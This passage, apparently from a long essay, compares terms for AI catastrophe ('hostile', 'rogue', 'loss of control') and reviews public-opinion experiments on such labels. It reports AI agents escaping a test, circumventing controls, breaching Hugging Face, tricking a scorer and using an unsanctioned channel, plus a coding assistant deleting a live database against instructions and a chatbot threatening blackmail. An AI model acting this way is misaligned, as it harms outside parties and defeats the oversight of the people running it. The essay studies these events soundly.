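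"Hostile" implies enmity, which the usual argument about misalignment doesn't depend on. Uuk and colleagues summarise that argument as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these things help with almost any goal. A system whose only goal was to finish a calculation could resist being switched off for the same reason as one that hated people. The objection that machines can't hate therefore counts against the word "hostile" but doesn't refute the argument.

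The best defence of "hostile" comes from computer security, where people use it to describe conduct. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets out how companies can meet their duties for general-purpose AI under EU law, defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems". Its examples include a model that copies itself out of secure storage. Security staff can treat such a model as hostile without a theory about what it feels. If the 2017 commenter meant "hostile" in this sense, the phrase was more accurate than Sharkey acknowledged, though few people outside security would understand it that way.

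### Misaligned, rogue, uncontrolled, power-seeking

Other adjectives could replace "hostile", and each would give a listener a different idea of what had gone wrong.

"Misaligned" doesn't imply malice, but it conveys almost nothing about the scale of a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to an early version of a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin him, because nobody had intended this. Uuk and colleagues point out that aligning a system with its developer's aims is enough to keep it controllable but isn't necessary, since other safeguards might restrain a misaligned one. "Permanent loss of control of a misaligned AI system" would fix the commenter's phrase without making it redundant, although "misaligned" is still jargon.

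"Uncontrolled" is the plainest of the four. It describes the relation between people and the machine without implying a motive, so it fits both a power-seeking system and one that is merely unpredictable. Uuk and colleagues regard a system that actively resists correction as much harder to recover from, but the word doesn't convey this resistance, which is the part of the argument that most distinguishes AI from a runaway lorry.

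"Rogue" does suggest resistance. Rogue traders have broken the rules and rogue elephants have left the herd, so the word implies that the system once behaved. It doesn't indicate much about scale, since a rogue trader may lose a few thousand pounds or bring down a bank. Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue AIs as "systems that pursue goals against our interests" and distinguish them from accidents, which they blame on organisations. Their chapter on rogue AIs opens with two chatbots, including Microsoft's Tay, which began writing hateful tweets within a day of its release. They also list "unleashing rogue AIs" among the things malicious people might do. Society would consider an AI rogue if somebody deliberately built it to cause havoc, even though it was obeying its maker.

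"Power-seeking" comes closest to explaining why control might be hard to regain, but it is easy to misunderstand because it makes people think of dictators. Uuk and colleagues explain that they don't mean political or economic power in the everyday sense. The EU code puts "power-seeking", "colluding" and "goal-pursuing" in quotation marks in its list of model tendencies, perhaps because its drafters were uneasy about applying human words to software. A few lines later, its definition of loss of control uses "power-seeking behaviour" without quotation marks.

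If a speaker can use only one adjective, "uncontrolled" seems the safest choice and "rogue" the most vivid. Neither conveys the scale of the disaster, so the speaker still has to state it.

### The official definitions

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all worried about machines that people couldn't control, but "loss of control" only recently became the name of a policy category. Stix and colleagues suspect this is why so few of the works they reviewed used the term. The official definitions differ most on whether a small, quickly corrected failure counts.

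The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted a case as loss of control only if there was "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noticed that this left open whether a case counted if people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 edition includes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly. It also distinguishes loss of control from the ordinary misbehaviour of present-day systems. Severity can still vary, but the report says that some experts take the marginalisation or extinction of humanity seriously as possible outcomes. A reader who knows this definition can infer from "loss of control" that the situation is grave and hard to reverse.

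The EU code's definition is much looser. Losing just one of the abilities to direct, modify or shut down a model is enough to count as loss of control, so a model that people can switch off still qualifies if they can't reliably direct it. Stix and colleagues thought that products already on sale might meet this definition, such as a coding assistant that wiped a company's live database after explicit instructions not to change anything. Nobody had trouble regaining control of the assistant, so it would fall outside the International AI Safety Report's definition.

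The code conveys scale outside its definition of loss of control, by listing it under the heading of "systemic risk". Under EU law, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the European market that can spread widely. Being "difficult or impossible to reverse" is on a separate list of characteristics that contribute to such a risk but aren't essential. CSET explains that companies must always assess loss of control, along with three other risks. An official who knows the whole code will therefore understand from the heading that "loss of control" refers to something large, but someone who sees only the definition quoted in an article will miss this.

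Stix and colleagues collected several more definitions, and the differences between them are wide.

| Source of the definition | Part that determines its breadth | Are small, reversible cases included? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" | No |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | People can't "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Yes, apart from the requirement that the risk be systemic |
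| US Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | The system, among other possibilities, "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" | Yes |
| RAND, a research organisation (2025) | The consequences are "unintended and potentially catastrophic" | Possibly, as the catastrophe need not happen |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Shanghai (2025) | Systems outside anyone's control pose "catastrophic and existential risks" | No |
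| Uuk and colleagues | Developers can't reliably predict or steer the system | Yes |

Taken literally, the Senate bill would count it as loss of control if a chatbot answered in French when its operator had specified English. The bill's definition ends by mentioning behaviour "harmful to humanity", but the phrase seems to apply only to the final item in a long list. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control in terms of setting and achieving goals, and concludes that the potential for losing control to AI has long existed.

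Broad definitions suit regulators for much the same reason as California's low death-toll threshold does, but they mean that "loss of control" no longer conveys scale. Stix and colleagues worry that people will raise the alarm over minor events and that officials will then become sceptical about the larger danger. Adding a grade to the phrase would help show how serious an event is. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Level 5 means that corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs at scale, so "Level 5 loss of control" would convey the scale to anyone who knew the levels.

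Researchers who assess the danger can have the same difficulty with their conclusions. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of behaviour that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation, in models available up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that it pointed towards the danger but came from studies with serious limitations. They explain more than once that the label describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely, but most people who see it in a headline will think it does.

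### Naming the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 writers had a real event to name, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face published the first public account on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an "intrusion" and a "campaign" by an "autonomous AI agent system", and called the agents "the attacker's agents", as if a person were behind them. Hugging Face also reported the matter to the police. Its wording was typical of how companies describe a crime, and was closer to "hostile" than anything OpenAI wrote later. The statement didn't use "rogue" or "escaped", but one reader still commented that it was the plot of a Terminator film.

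Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described a shift from AI-assisted hacking to "AI-led operations". The term "AI-led" was striking because nobody had yet ruled out that a human was directing the breach.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible, under the headline "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Somebody who read only the headline could easily miss that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The text below it was more explicit. It called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving a test and going to "extreme lengths" for a narrow goal. This description is close to Sharkey's account of an AI accident.

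Evidence from the victim's side supported that reading. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The reporter wasn't sure whether this made the episode more or less scary. That uncertainty seems fair, since an attacker that wishes its victim no harm has no hostility to defuse, and nobody would have predicted the attack by looking for hostility.

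The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) covers both sides of this in the title *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. "Attack" conveys what Hugging Face experienced, and "accidental" conveys that nobody at OpenAI had ordered it. As in "global catastrophic AI accidents", an adjective corrects the impression that the noun gives. The name doesn't settle how much OpenAI should have foreseen.

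That became the main subject in late August, when OpenAI published a technical report. The report's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), kept the word "incident" but stated plainly that the models had "circumvented controls" and compromised another company's systems, and it described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In July OpenAI had presented the same models as too devoted to the task. The two descriptions are compatible if the models followed the letter of the test but defeated its purpose. Still, "misaligned" sounds like a defect that somebody should have fixed, while "hyperfocused" sounds like too much zeal.

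Others chose names that put the fault in different places. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized the company's inaction. The consultancy IANS went further, with a title that blamed the failure entirely on people, *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Fortune (2026), reporting on the same document, called the event a "rogue AI incident", and the news agency MLex, in *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026), wrote that the models had "escaped a testing environment".

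METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, investigated the episode with Redwood Research. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used "hacking incident" and wrote that the agents had tried to "trick the scorer" and had used an "unsanctioned" message board. METR, in its own introduction, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, described a "multi-day hack". These words are more specific than OpenAI's and less dramatic than "rogue". "Cheat" and "trick" attribute intentions to the agents, but those of a dishonest student rather than an enemy.

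Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's first statement used the phrase "loss of control". The event looks like a fairly clear example under the EU code's definition, since OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its models. It doesn't meet the definition in the International AI Safety Report, because Hugging Face contained the intrusion and OpenAI deactivated the prototype mainly responsible. A company that announced a "loss of control" would therefore have been alarmist by one of these two official standards, which may be reason enough to write "incident".

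The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, had to name a similar event within weeks. On 28 July it discovered that agents in one of its own evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 runs, and described them as "autonomous, unsanctioned". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* used one of AISI's adjectives in the text but "rogue" in the headline. Willison was again struck by the lack of intent, writing in *Incident Report* (2026) that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

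"Unsanctioned" is a careful choice because it means only that nobody approved the action, and it is unclear how far the agents had disobeyed anyone. Out-Law, a legal news service, quoted AISI's explanation that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". But OpenAI said that its model's two actions had used the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. "Rogue" is easier to justify for those two than for the rest. "Escaped" would have been wrong for all 19, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

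Opinions differed on whether the names were too strong or too weak. AISI asked people to interpret the event "with caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, and Out-Law mentioned commentators who suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. But AISI also told The Guardian that it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. "Unsanctioned incident" hardly conveys that, since the term could also describe an employee leaving a door unlocked.

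"Rogue" has a different fault. It leaves out the people involved. OpenAI had deliberately run its test without its normal safeguards, and AISI had disabled some of the models' protections to measure their full abilities. A headline about rogue agents makes both facts easy to overlook, though neither excuses the models' behaviour as a safety matter. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and found that one of the main uses of such framings is to decide who is responsible for AI's effects. They cite an earlier warning that debates about AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for that of the humans behind the harm. "Escaped" is accurate about OpenAI's test environment, but it may mislead in a similar way because a reader could picture a machine still at large.

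As a short name, "accidental AI attack" seems better than any official one. It conveys that an AI harmed an outsider and that nobody wanted the harm. It also sounds more serious than "incident" without implying that the AI is an enemy.

### "Super Intelligence" in Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the US government adopted the term "super intelligence", which doesn't mention any danger. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which the Associated Press described as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, external auditors and board committees. A few days later, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

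The name conveys how capable the technology might become but not what could go wrong. One advantage over "AI accidents" is that nobody will think of a robot bumping into a wall. The accord reverses Sharkey's strategy of starting with familiar accidents, since its title refers to superintelligence although its measures are fairly ordinary corporate governance. Someone could support every measure without believing that superintelligence is possible, and someone who fears extinction could find the title apt but the measures far too weak.

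The American and Chinese governments had already differed slightly over the term. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios and Reuters reported that, in the American account, both governments had agreed to the term, and that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. In its own statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

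## Whether a label changes how large a disaster people imagine

Sharkey thought few people would hear "AI accidents" and picture robots bumping into things, while his critics thought many would. Settling this would take an experiment that changes only the name of the danger.

Most experiments on warnings about AI, including Seismic's message test and the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, changed the subject of the warning along with its wording. Any difference in how people responded may therefore be due entirely to the subject rather than the word "catastrophic".

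### The same articles in different words

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied language that describes AI as if it were human, as "hostile" and "rogue" do. They took three published articles about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and three about recommendation systems, which suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon. They edited each set into two versions on the same subject, one describing the systems in human terms and the other in neutral terms.

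The human-like version described the software as acting on its own, with verbs normally used for people. The neutral version described it as a tool or used a plainer verb. For example, the human-like wording of one passage was that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the neutral wording was that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

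Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues surveyed 900 people in the United States who had no background in computing. Each person answered questions before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people. Of these, 366 had read a human-like packet and 352 a neutral one.

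The other 97 had read a packet that Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday". It contained unedited excerpts from Hendrycks and colleagues' overview of catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Hou and colleagues included the packet to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all. Without that check, finding no difference between the edited versions would mean little.

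Hou and colleagues reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 for a difference means that the observed answers are ten times as probable if the reading made a difference as they are if it made none. The researchers treated factors above 3 as moderate evidence, factors above 10 as strong evidence, and anything between a third and 3 as inconclusive. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there is no difference.

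| Belief | Average change after the warning packet | Bayes factor for a change after the warning packet | Bayes factor against any difference between human-like and neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | 147,324 | 8.21 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | 36.87 | 7.96 |
| People may lose control of AI | −0.14 | 0.68 | 7.14 |
| AI will replace human workers (six questions combined) | 0.00 | 0.14 | 9.17 |

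The edited wording had little effect. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the last, whether AI would match human teachers. The warning packet did change people's views of safety testing and of AI's effect on society. The factor of 147,324 is very strong evidence that views of AI's effect on society changed, but it doesn't measure the size of the change, which was 0.40 points on a five-point scale.

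The result for loss of control is the most relevant to the 2017 argument and the hardest to interpret. After eight pages of warnings, readers' agreement that people might lose control of AI fell slightly, and the Bayes factor of 0.68 was inconclusive. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading. The earlier ones were easy to accept, such as whether AI can influence people's opinions, and the later ones were more extreme, such as whether people may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, by 0.14 among people who read the warnings and by 0.29 to 0.75 among those who read the explanatory articles. The warnings may well have made loss of control seem more likely than it otherwise would have, but Hou and colleagues didn't report a test comparing the warning group with the others.

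The questions about safety testing also changed between the surveys. That change is less of a concern, because confidence in testing rose in the other four groups and fell only in the warning group. The question about society was the same in both surveys.

How strongly the results favour "no difference" depends on how large a difference the researchers expected. They assumed that any effect would typically be about an eighth of the width of the scale, or half a point on a five-point question. A true effect of a tenth of a point would therefore look much more like no effect than like the expected one. When they repeated the analysis for each technology with an expected effect half as large, the number of outcomes giving at least moderate evidence of no difference fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues describe the results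 as generally consistent across these settings. That is a fair description of the direction of the results, but the evidence against a small effect is weak.

They also acknowledge that one session can't show the effect of reading the same language for years, and that even a small effect could matter across a very large audience. Their participants weren't representative of the country in age or education. They also read several pages closely enough to pass a comprehension test, so they had plenty of information besides the choice of verb. The wording may matter more to somebody who sees only a headline.

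The experiment also doesn't rule out that the word "hostile" changes how large a disaster people imagine, since "hostile" is far less friendly than "thinks". Its questions didn't cover how many people an AI disaster might kill or whether humanity could recover from it.

Hou and colleagues also report a smaller result on how warnings spread. Participants wrote a short description of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading the warning packet. The paper claims "strong evidence" that the packet made people use more human-like language about AI, but the Bayes factor is 2.671, which is inconclusive by the paper's own standard.

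### An article compared with a sentence

Hou and colleagues had some reason to expect the warning packet to work. They cite an experiment by Risa Palm and colleagues, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, which tested whole arguments about AI. In May 2024, Palm and colleagues gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, and others an article of similar length on its dangers. The articles covered the same topics, such as health care, jobs, education and public safety, but reached opposite conclusions. A control group of 1,330 read only a short definition.

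The negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and the positive one raised them by 0.40. The negative article also reduced support for developing AI and increased support for federal regulation. The positive article increased support for development but didn't reduce support for regulation.

These are sizeable effects from a few minutes' reading. The estimates may be slightly too high, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article and had no equivalent way to remove careless people from the control group. The researchers also say they can't separate the effects of the several arguments in each article. Their experiment supports the view that content changes opinions about AI, but we can't learn from it what a name for the danger contributes.

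Single sentences have had a much smaller effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Palm and colleagues gave some people a sentence saying that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and others a sentence saying that it "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the grim one, and 58% among people who read neither. Pictures, even those of menacing AIs from films, made no difference to opinion.

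Explicitly mentioning the end of humanity reduced support for AI by about three percentage points, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a phrase alone will persuade people. But the question was about support for AI, not about the size of the danger. A reader could have vividly imagined the end of humanity, thought it unlikely, and still supported the technology.

### What a term brings to mind

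An older survey, which GovAI published in 2019, did examine what people picture. It asked 2,000 Americans which of ten applications used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". Each person saw only one of the four terms.

The term affected answers for nine of the ten applications, including Google Search, Netflix recommendations and driverless cars, but not for social robots. After adjustment for time spent on the survey, people who saw "automation" picked about one more application than people who saw "AI", and people who saw "robotics" picked about half an application fewer. Some of the odder answers came from inattention, as people who seemed not to be concentrating were more likely to miss applications with "robots" in the name when asked about robotics.

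In another part of the survey, GovAI asked people whether they agreed that a technology should be carefully managed. It called the technology "AI" for some people, "AI and robots" for others and "robots" for the rest, and found no reliable difference between the three groups' answers.

These results suggest that a term can change what people picture without changing what they want done about it. If the same is true of terms for AI catastrophe, the 2017 commenter could be right that "accidents" makes people imagine something too small, and Sharkey could still use it without losing support for safety measures. I wouldn't rely heavily on this, though, because about 82% of the Americans in the survey agreed that AI and robots needed careful management, which left little room for a more alarming term to raise the figure. The terms were also all ordinary names for a technology, and none indicated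 how much harm it might do.

### "Crisis" and "emergency"

Climate researchers have come closer to testing words that convey magnitude. The Guardian changed its style guide in 2019 to favour "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" because it found "climate change" "too passive and gentle" (Young, 2025, for the British Psychological Society). The 2017 commenter made almost the same complaint about "AI accidents".

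Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, tested the three terms in news posts made to look like tweets, with 2,333 participants according to New Statesman (2021). The posts covered the effects of climate change, action to deal with it, or both. Each had a headline, an image and the opening of a story, and appeared under the name of the Associated Press, according to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021). Most people see news on social media in roughly this form, so the design gave the label a better chance of affecting readers than eight pages of text would.

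The terms made no difference to fear, hope, support for climate policies, intended political action, or the belief that people can solve the problem together. "Climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy. As with AI, the content mattered more than the label. News posts about the effects of climate change made people more afraid and less confident that anything could be done.

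Results from other countries may differ. Grist describes a 2020 experiment in Taiwan in which "climate crisis" backfired among people with a conservative outlook, an effect that Feldman and Hart didn't find in the United States.

In a larger study published in 2024, Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California and her colleagues randomly assigned Americans to one of five terms: "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis", "climate emergency" and "climate justice". National Observer (2024) reports that roughly 70% of people were concerned about "climate change" and "global warming", 65% about "climate crisis" and "climate emergency", and 48% about "climate justice". The stronger terms didn't make the problem seem more urgent either. The term had less effect on people's willingness to support climate policies or eat less red meat, though "climate justice" again scored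 lowest.

Bruine de Bruin's explanation is familiarity. USC Price School reports that close to 90% of people knew "climate change" and "global warming", but far fewer knew the other terms. She points out that it is hard to worry about something you aren't sure you have heard of. If she is right, "global catastrophic AI accidents" would start at a disadvantage however accurate it was, though that might shrink as people got used to the phrase. Familiarity probably isn't the whole explanation for "climate justice", which also changes the subject from the danger to who bears the harm.

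Labels sometimes matter in climate surveys, but the results are mixed. ScienceBlog's *It's all in a name* describes an experiment with 2,267 American adults, in which more people believed in "climate change" than in "global warming". By contrast, the Center for Climate Change Communication's *Global Warming vs Climate Change* (2014) describes a nationally representative experiment that linked "global warming" to stronger emotional engagement, more support for action and, among some people, greater certainty that it was happening. By 2024 the two terms produced about the same level of concern. Their associations may have changed, or the difference may always have depended on which question the researchers asked.

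The climate results may not apply to AI. Most Americans already had an opinion about climate change before they saw a new name for it, while many have never thought about an AI catastrophe and might take more of their idea of it from the label. "Crisis" and "emergency" also convey urgency more than size, since even a burst pipe can be an emergency.

### Questions put to AI researchers

Even specialists, who have thought about AI catastrophe, give answers that vary with the wording. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another set of researchers, asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", gave a median of 10%.

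The catastrophe in the narrower question can't be more likely than the one in the general question, because the general question includes it. Naming a cause probably made the disaster seem more plausible by helping researchers imagine how it would happen. This favours "loss of control" over terms that describe only an outcome. The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% is less dramatic than it sounds, because people tend to give round numbers and a median can easily jump from one to the next. The mean answers were closer, at about 16% and 19%.

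The added words also supplied a cause, so they were more than a label. And the researchers were estimating how likely a disaster was after AI Impacts had told them how bad it would be. A phrase might have a larger or smaller effect on members of the public who had to judge the scale of the disaster for themselves.

### Whether extinction seems worse than other disasters

Even if a label correctly conveys the size of a catastrophe, people may not see why the size matters. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber examined this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) with 2,507 people from samples of the British and American public and of British students. In a comparison adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, participants considered a world with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity, and one that killed everyone. They then judged whether the difference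 was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

Parfit thought the step to extinction was much worse, because it would also destroy everything humanity might have gone on to do. Most people who got no further prompting disagreed. They thought extinction would be very bad and that people should prevent it, but not that it would be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left survivors who could rebuild.

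More people sided with Parfit when Schubert and colleagues asked them to think about the long-term consequences, or described an extinction that caused less immediate suffering. Most did when told that the future would be extremely good if humanity survived. The researchers concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and don't think much about the future that would be lost.

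This makes it hard to convey the distinction between a global catastrophic risk and an existential one. A listener can understand that "extinction" means everyone dies and that "global catastrophic" might not, and still feel that the two are about equally terrible. The commenter's word "permanent" has the same problem. A speaker who thinks permanence is the worst part will need to follow any of these terms with a sentence about what humanity would lose.

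### How large a test would have to be

Neither Hou and colleagues nor the climate researchers tested the phrases from the 2017 thread. A test would give everyone the same short news item, changing only the name of the danger, and ask how many people might die and whether humanity could recover. It should ask separately how bad the disaster would be, since people in Schubert's experiments could tell extinction from near-extinction without thinking extinction much worse. Guesses about deaths would range from a handful to eight billion, so letting people choose from ranges would be better than averaging the raw numbers.

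The test would also need a lot of people, because the effect is probably small. Researchers usually measure such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. The gap between 70% concern about "climate change" and 65% about "climate crisis" is about 0.11 standard deviations, so 0.1 is a reasonable target. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

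n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 reflects a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 reflects 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting a difference half as large, 0.05 standard deviations, would take four times as many people, or about 6,280 per wording.

By the same formula, Hou and colleagues' combined comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.21 standard deviations or more. For Feldman and Hart, the figure is about 0.14 if the groups for their three terms were equal in size. Either experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the 2024 climate survey.

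Comparing two phrases would take about 3,140 people. Comparing five, such as "AI risk", "AI accidents", the commenter's two suggestions and "human extinction from AI", would take 7,850. Five phrases make ten pairs, and testing all ten makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. With a standard correction for this, the study would need about 2,660 people per phrase, or 13,300 in total.

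Sharkey's definition of "AI accidents" includes the largest disasters, so he could argue that the term misleads only people who haven't heard the definition. To test this, researchers would show people either "AI accidents" or "global catastrophic AI accidents", with or without a definition, and see whether the definition eliminated the difference between the terms in how large a disaster people imagined. If that difference was 0.1 standard deviations without a definition and zero with one, detecting the change would take about 3,140 people in each of the four groups, or 12,560 in total.

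A difference of 0.1 standard deviations would matter very little in a single conversation. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had heard the stronger phrase would imagine the larger disaster about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the phrase made no difference. A campaign that reached millions of people might reasonably care about a difference that small, but someone explaining the danger to one official would do better to spend time on the explanation than on choosing a phrase.

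## Whether strong wording is dismissed as science fiction

Sharkey was guessing when he said that the phrase "permanent loss of control of a hostile AI system" would encourage a science-fiction interpretation. Many people who write about AI share his worry, but it combines several claims, any of which could be wrong.

### How the dismissal would work

The claim is that a phrase such as "hostile AI" reminds listeners of a film, most likely *The Terminator*. They then imagine details the speaker never mentioned, such as a machine that hates people, robots with guns, and a few heroes who win in the end. Because these details seem silly to them, they never consider the argument about badly designed objectives.

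Researchers would need to give people different phrases and ask what came to mind to test whether the phrase recalls a film. They could test whether the film gives people a false picture by asking what they thought the speaker was claiming, for instance whether the machine had to be malicious or have a body. Showing that the false picture makes people reject the warning is harder. The cleanest test would be to correct the picture for half of the people who had pictured a film, then see whether they took the warning more seriously than the other half.

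People also call claims science fiction for other reasons. A computer scientist may use the phrase because she has read the arguments carefully, found them weak, and thinks superintelligence is a century away. She might mention a film only because it makes her point quickly.

Steven Byrnes's experience doesn't quite fit the claim either. He fears that a machine will kill everyone against its makers' wishes, and his listeners called that idea science fiction. They were rejecting his actual position, so a milder term would have helped him only by hiding it for longer.

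### Why people reject the extinction statement

The 2023 statement on extinction is a useful test because few wordings are stronger. In a survey by Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed, so most people didn't dismiss it. The organisation then asked another 1,101 Americans, recruited online, whether they agreed and why. Of these, 342 disagreed, and two researchers sorted their explanations by theme, allowing more than one theme per explanation.

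| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| People will keep control of AI | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
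| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

Only about ten people brought up fiction. One of them thought that those who worry "watch a little too many sci fi movies".

The true figure may be higher, because the researchers counted only explicit statements. Some respondents seemed to be responding to a film they didn't name. They wrote that AI has no emotions and so no reason to take over, or that it couldn't take over without a body. But even if everyone who mentioned control, capability or bodies had a film in mind, and nobody was counted under two themes, they and the ten who mentioned fiction would make up only about 17% of the objectors. That is less than half the share who thought other problems mattered more.

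The people who said that AI wouldn't cause extinction are harder to classify, since many gave no reason. Rethink Priorities also warns that stated reasons may be rationalisations. For example, someone who found the word "extinction" ridiculous might then give climate change as her reason because it sounds more respectable.

The "not yet" answers suggest a different problem. One respondent had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had gone by. Many others seemed to think nobody needs to worry about extinction today if AI can't cause it today. A speaker can respond by explaining why preparations might take years, but a new name for the danger wouldn't help.

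These results apply to "extinction", a strong word for an outcome. The statement doesn't mention a hostile machine or a loss of control, and the word probably makes people think of dinosaurs before robots. The commenter's phrase from 2017 could well do worse.

The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts how many include AI without prompting. In samples of about 300, the share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly three to five percentage points, so the overall rise is probably real, although the step from 12% to 15% could be chance. The Observatory calls the method rough because some respondents didn't take the questions seriously.

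The survey counts "robots" as a mention of AI, so its results can't separate the influence of films such as The Terminator from that of arguments such as Nick Bostrom's. They do suggest that the association with films hasn't stopped a growing minority from naming AI as a possible cause of extinction.

Commenters objected that someone's top three doesn't show how likely they think each event is. The Existential Risk Observatory doubted that this made much difference, because most people regard human extinction as "extremely unlikely, almost absurd" and few have three other serious candidates in mind. If that is right, part of what looks like dismissal as science fiction may be a reaction to the idea of extinction from any cause, including an asteroid.

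### What specialists object to

Experts should find it easier to look past the association with science fiction and consider the argument, if they know it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that many don't. ("P(doom)" is slang for an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part.

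Of these experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, although the usual case for worrying about misaligned AI relies on it. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, but its results contradict this. The alignment problem was better known, but a third of the experts knew no more than the name.

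Those who knew the concepts tended to be more worried. One concept was scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who weren't.

Field, mentioning the Terminator, suggests as one possible explanation that public debate presents cartoonish versions of the danger and even experts seldom come across the technical work. This is a conjecture, though it fits the dismissal claim. None of the questions about concepts or beliefs mentioned films, and cause and effect could be reversed, since people who already find the danger silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

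The survey also asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. Field published ten selected answers without saying how common each view was. One respondent named the idea that AI will become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". A safety researcher could have given the same answer, since the usual argument for catastrophic risk requires neither consciousness nor malice, so it does not necessarily dismiss the risk. Two other respondents objected to the emphasis on "evil AI" or "rogue AI" but still expected serious harm, and were more concerned about unethical companies or slow damage to society.

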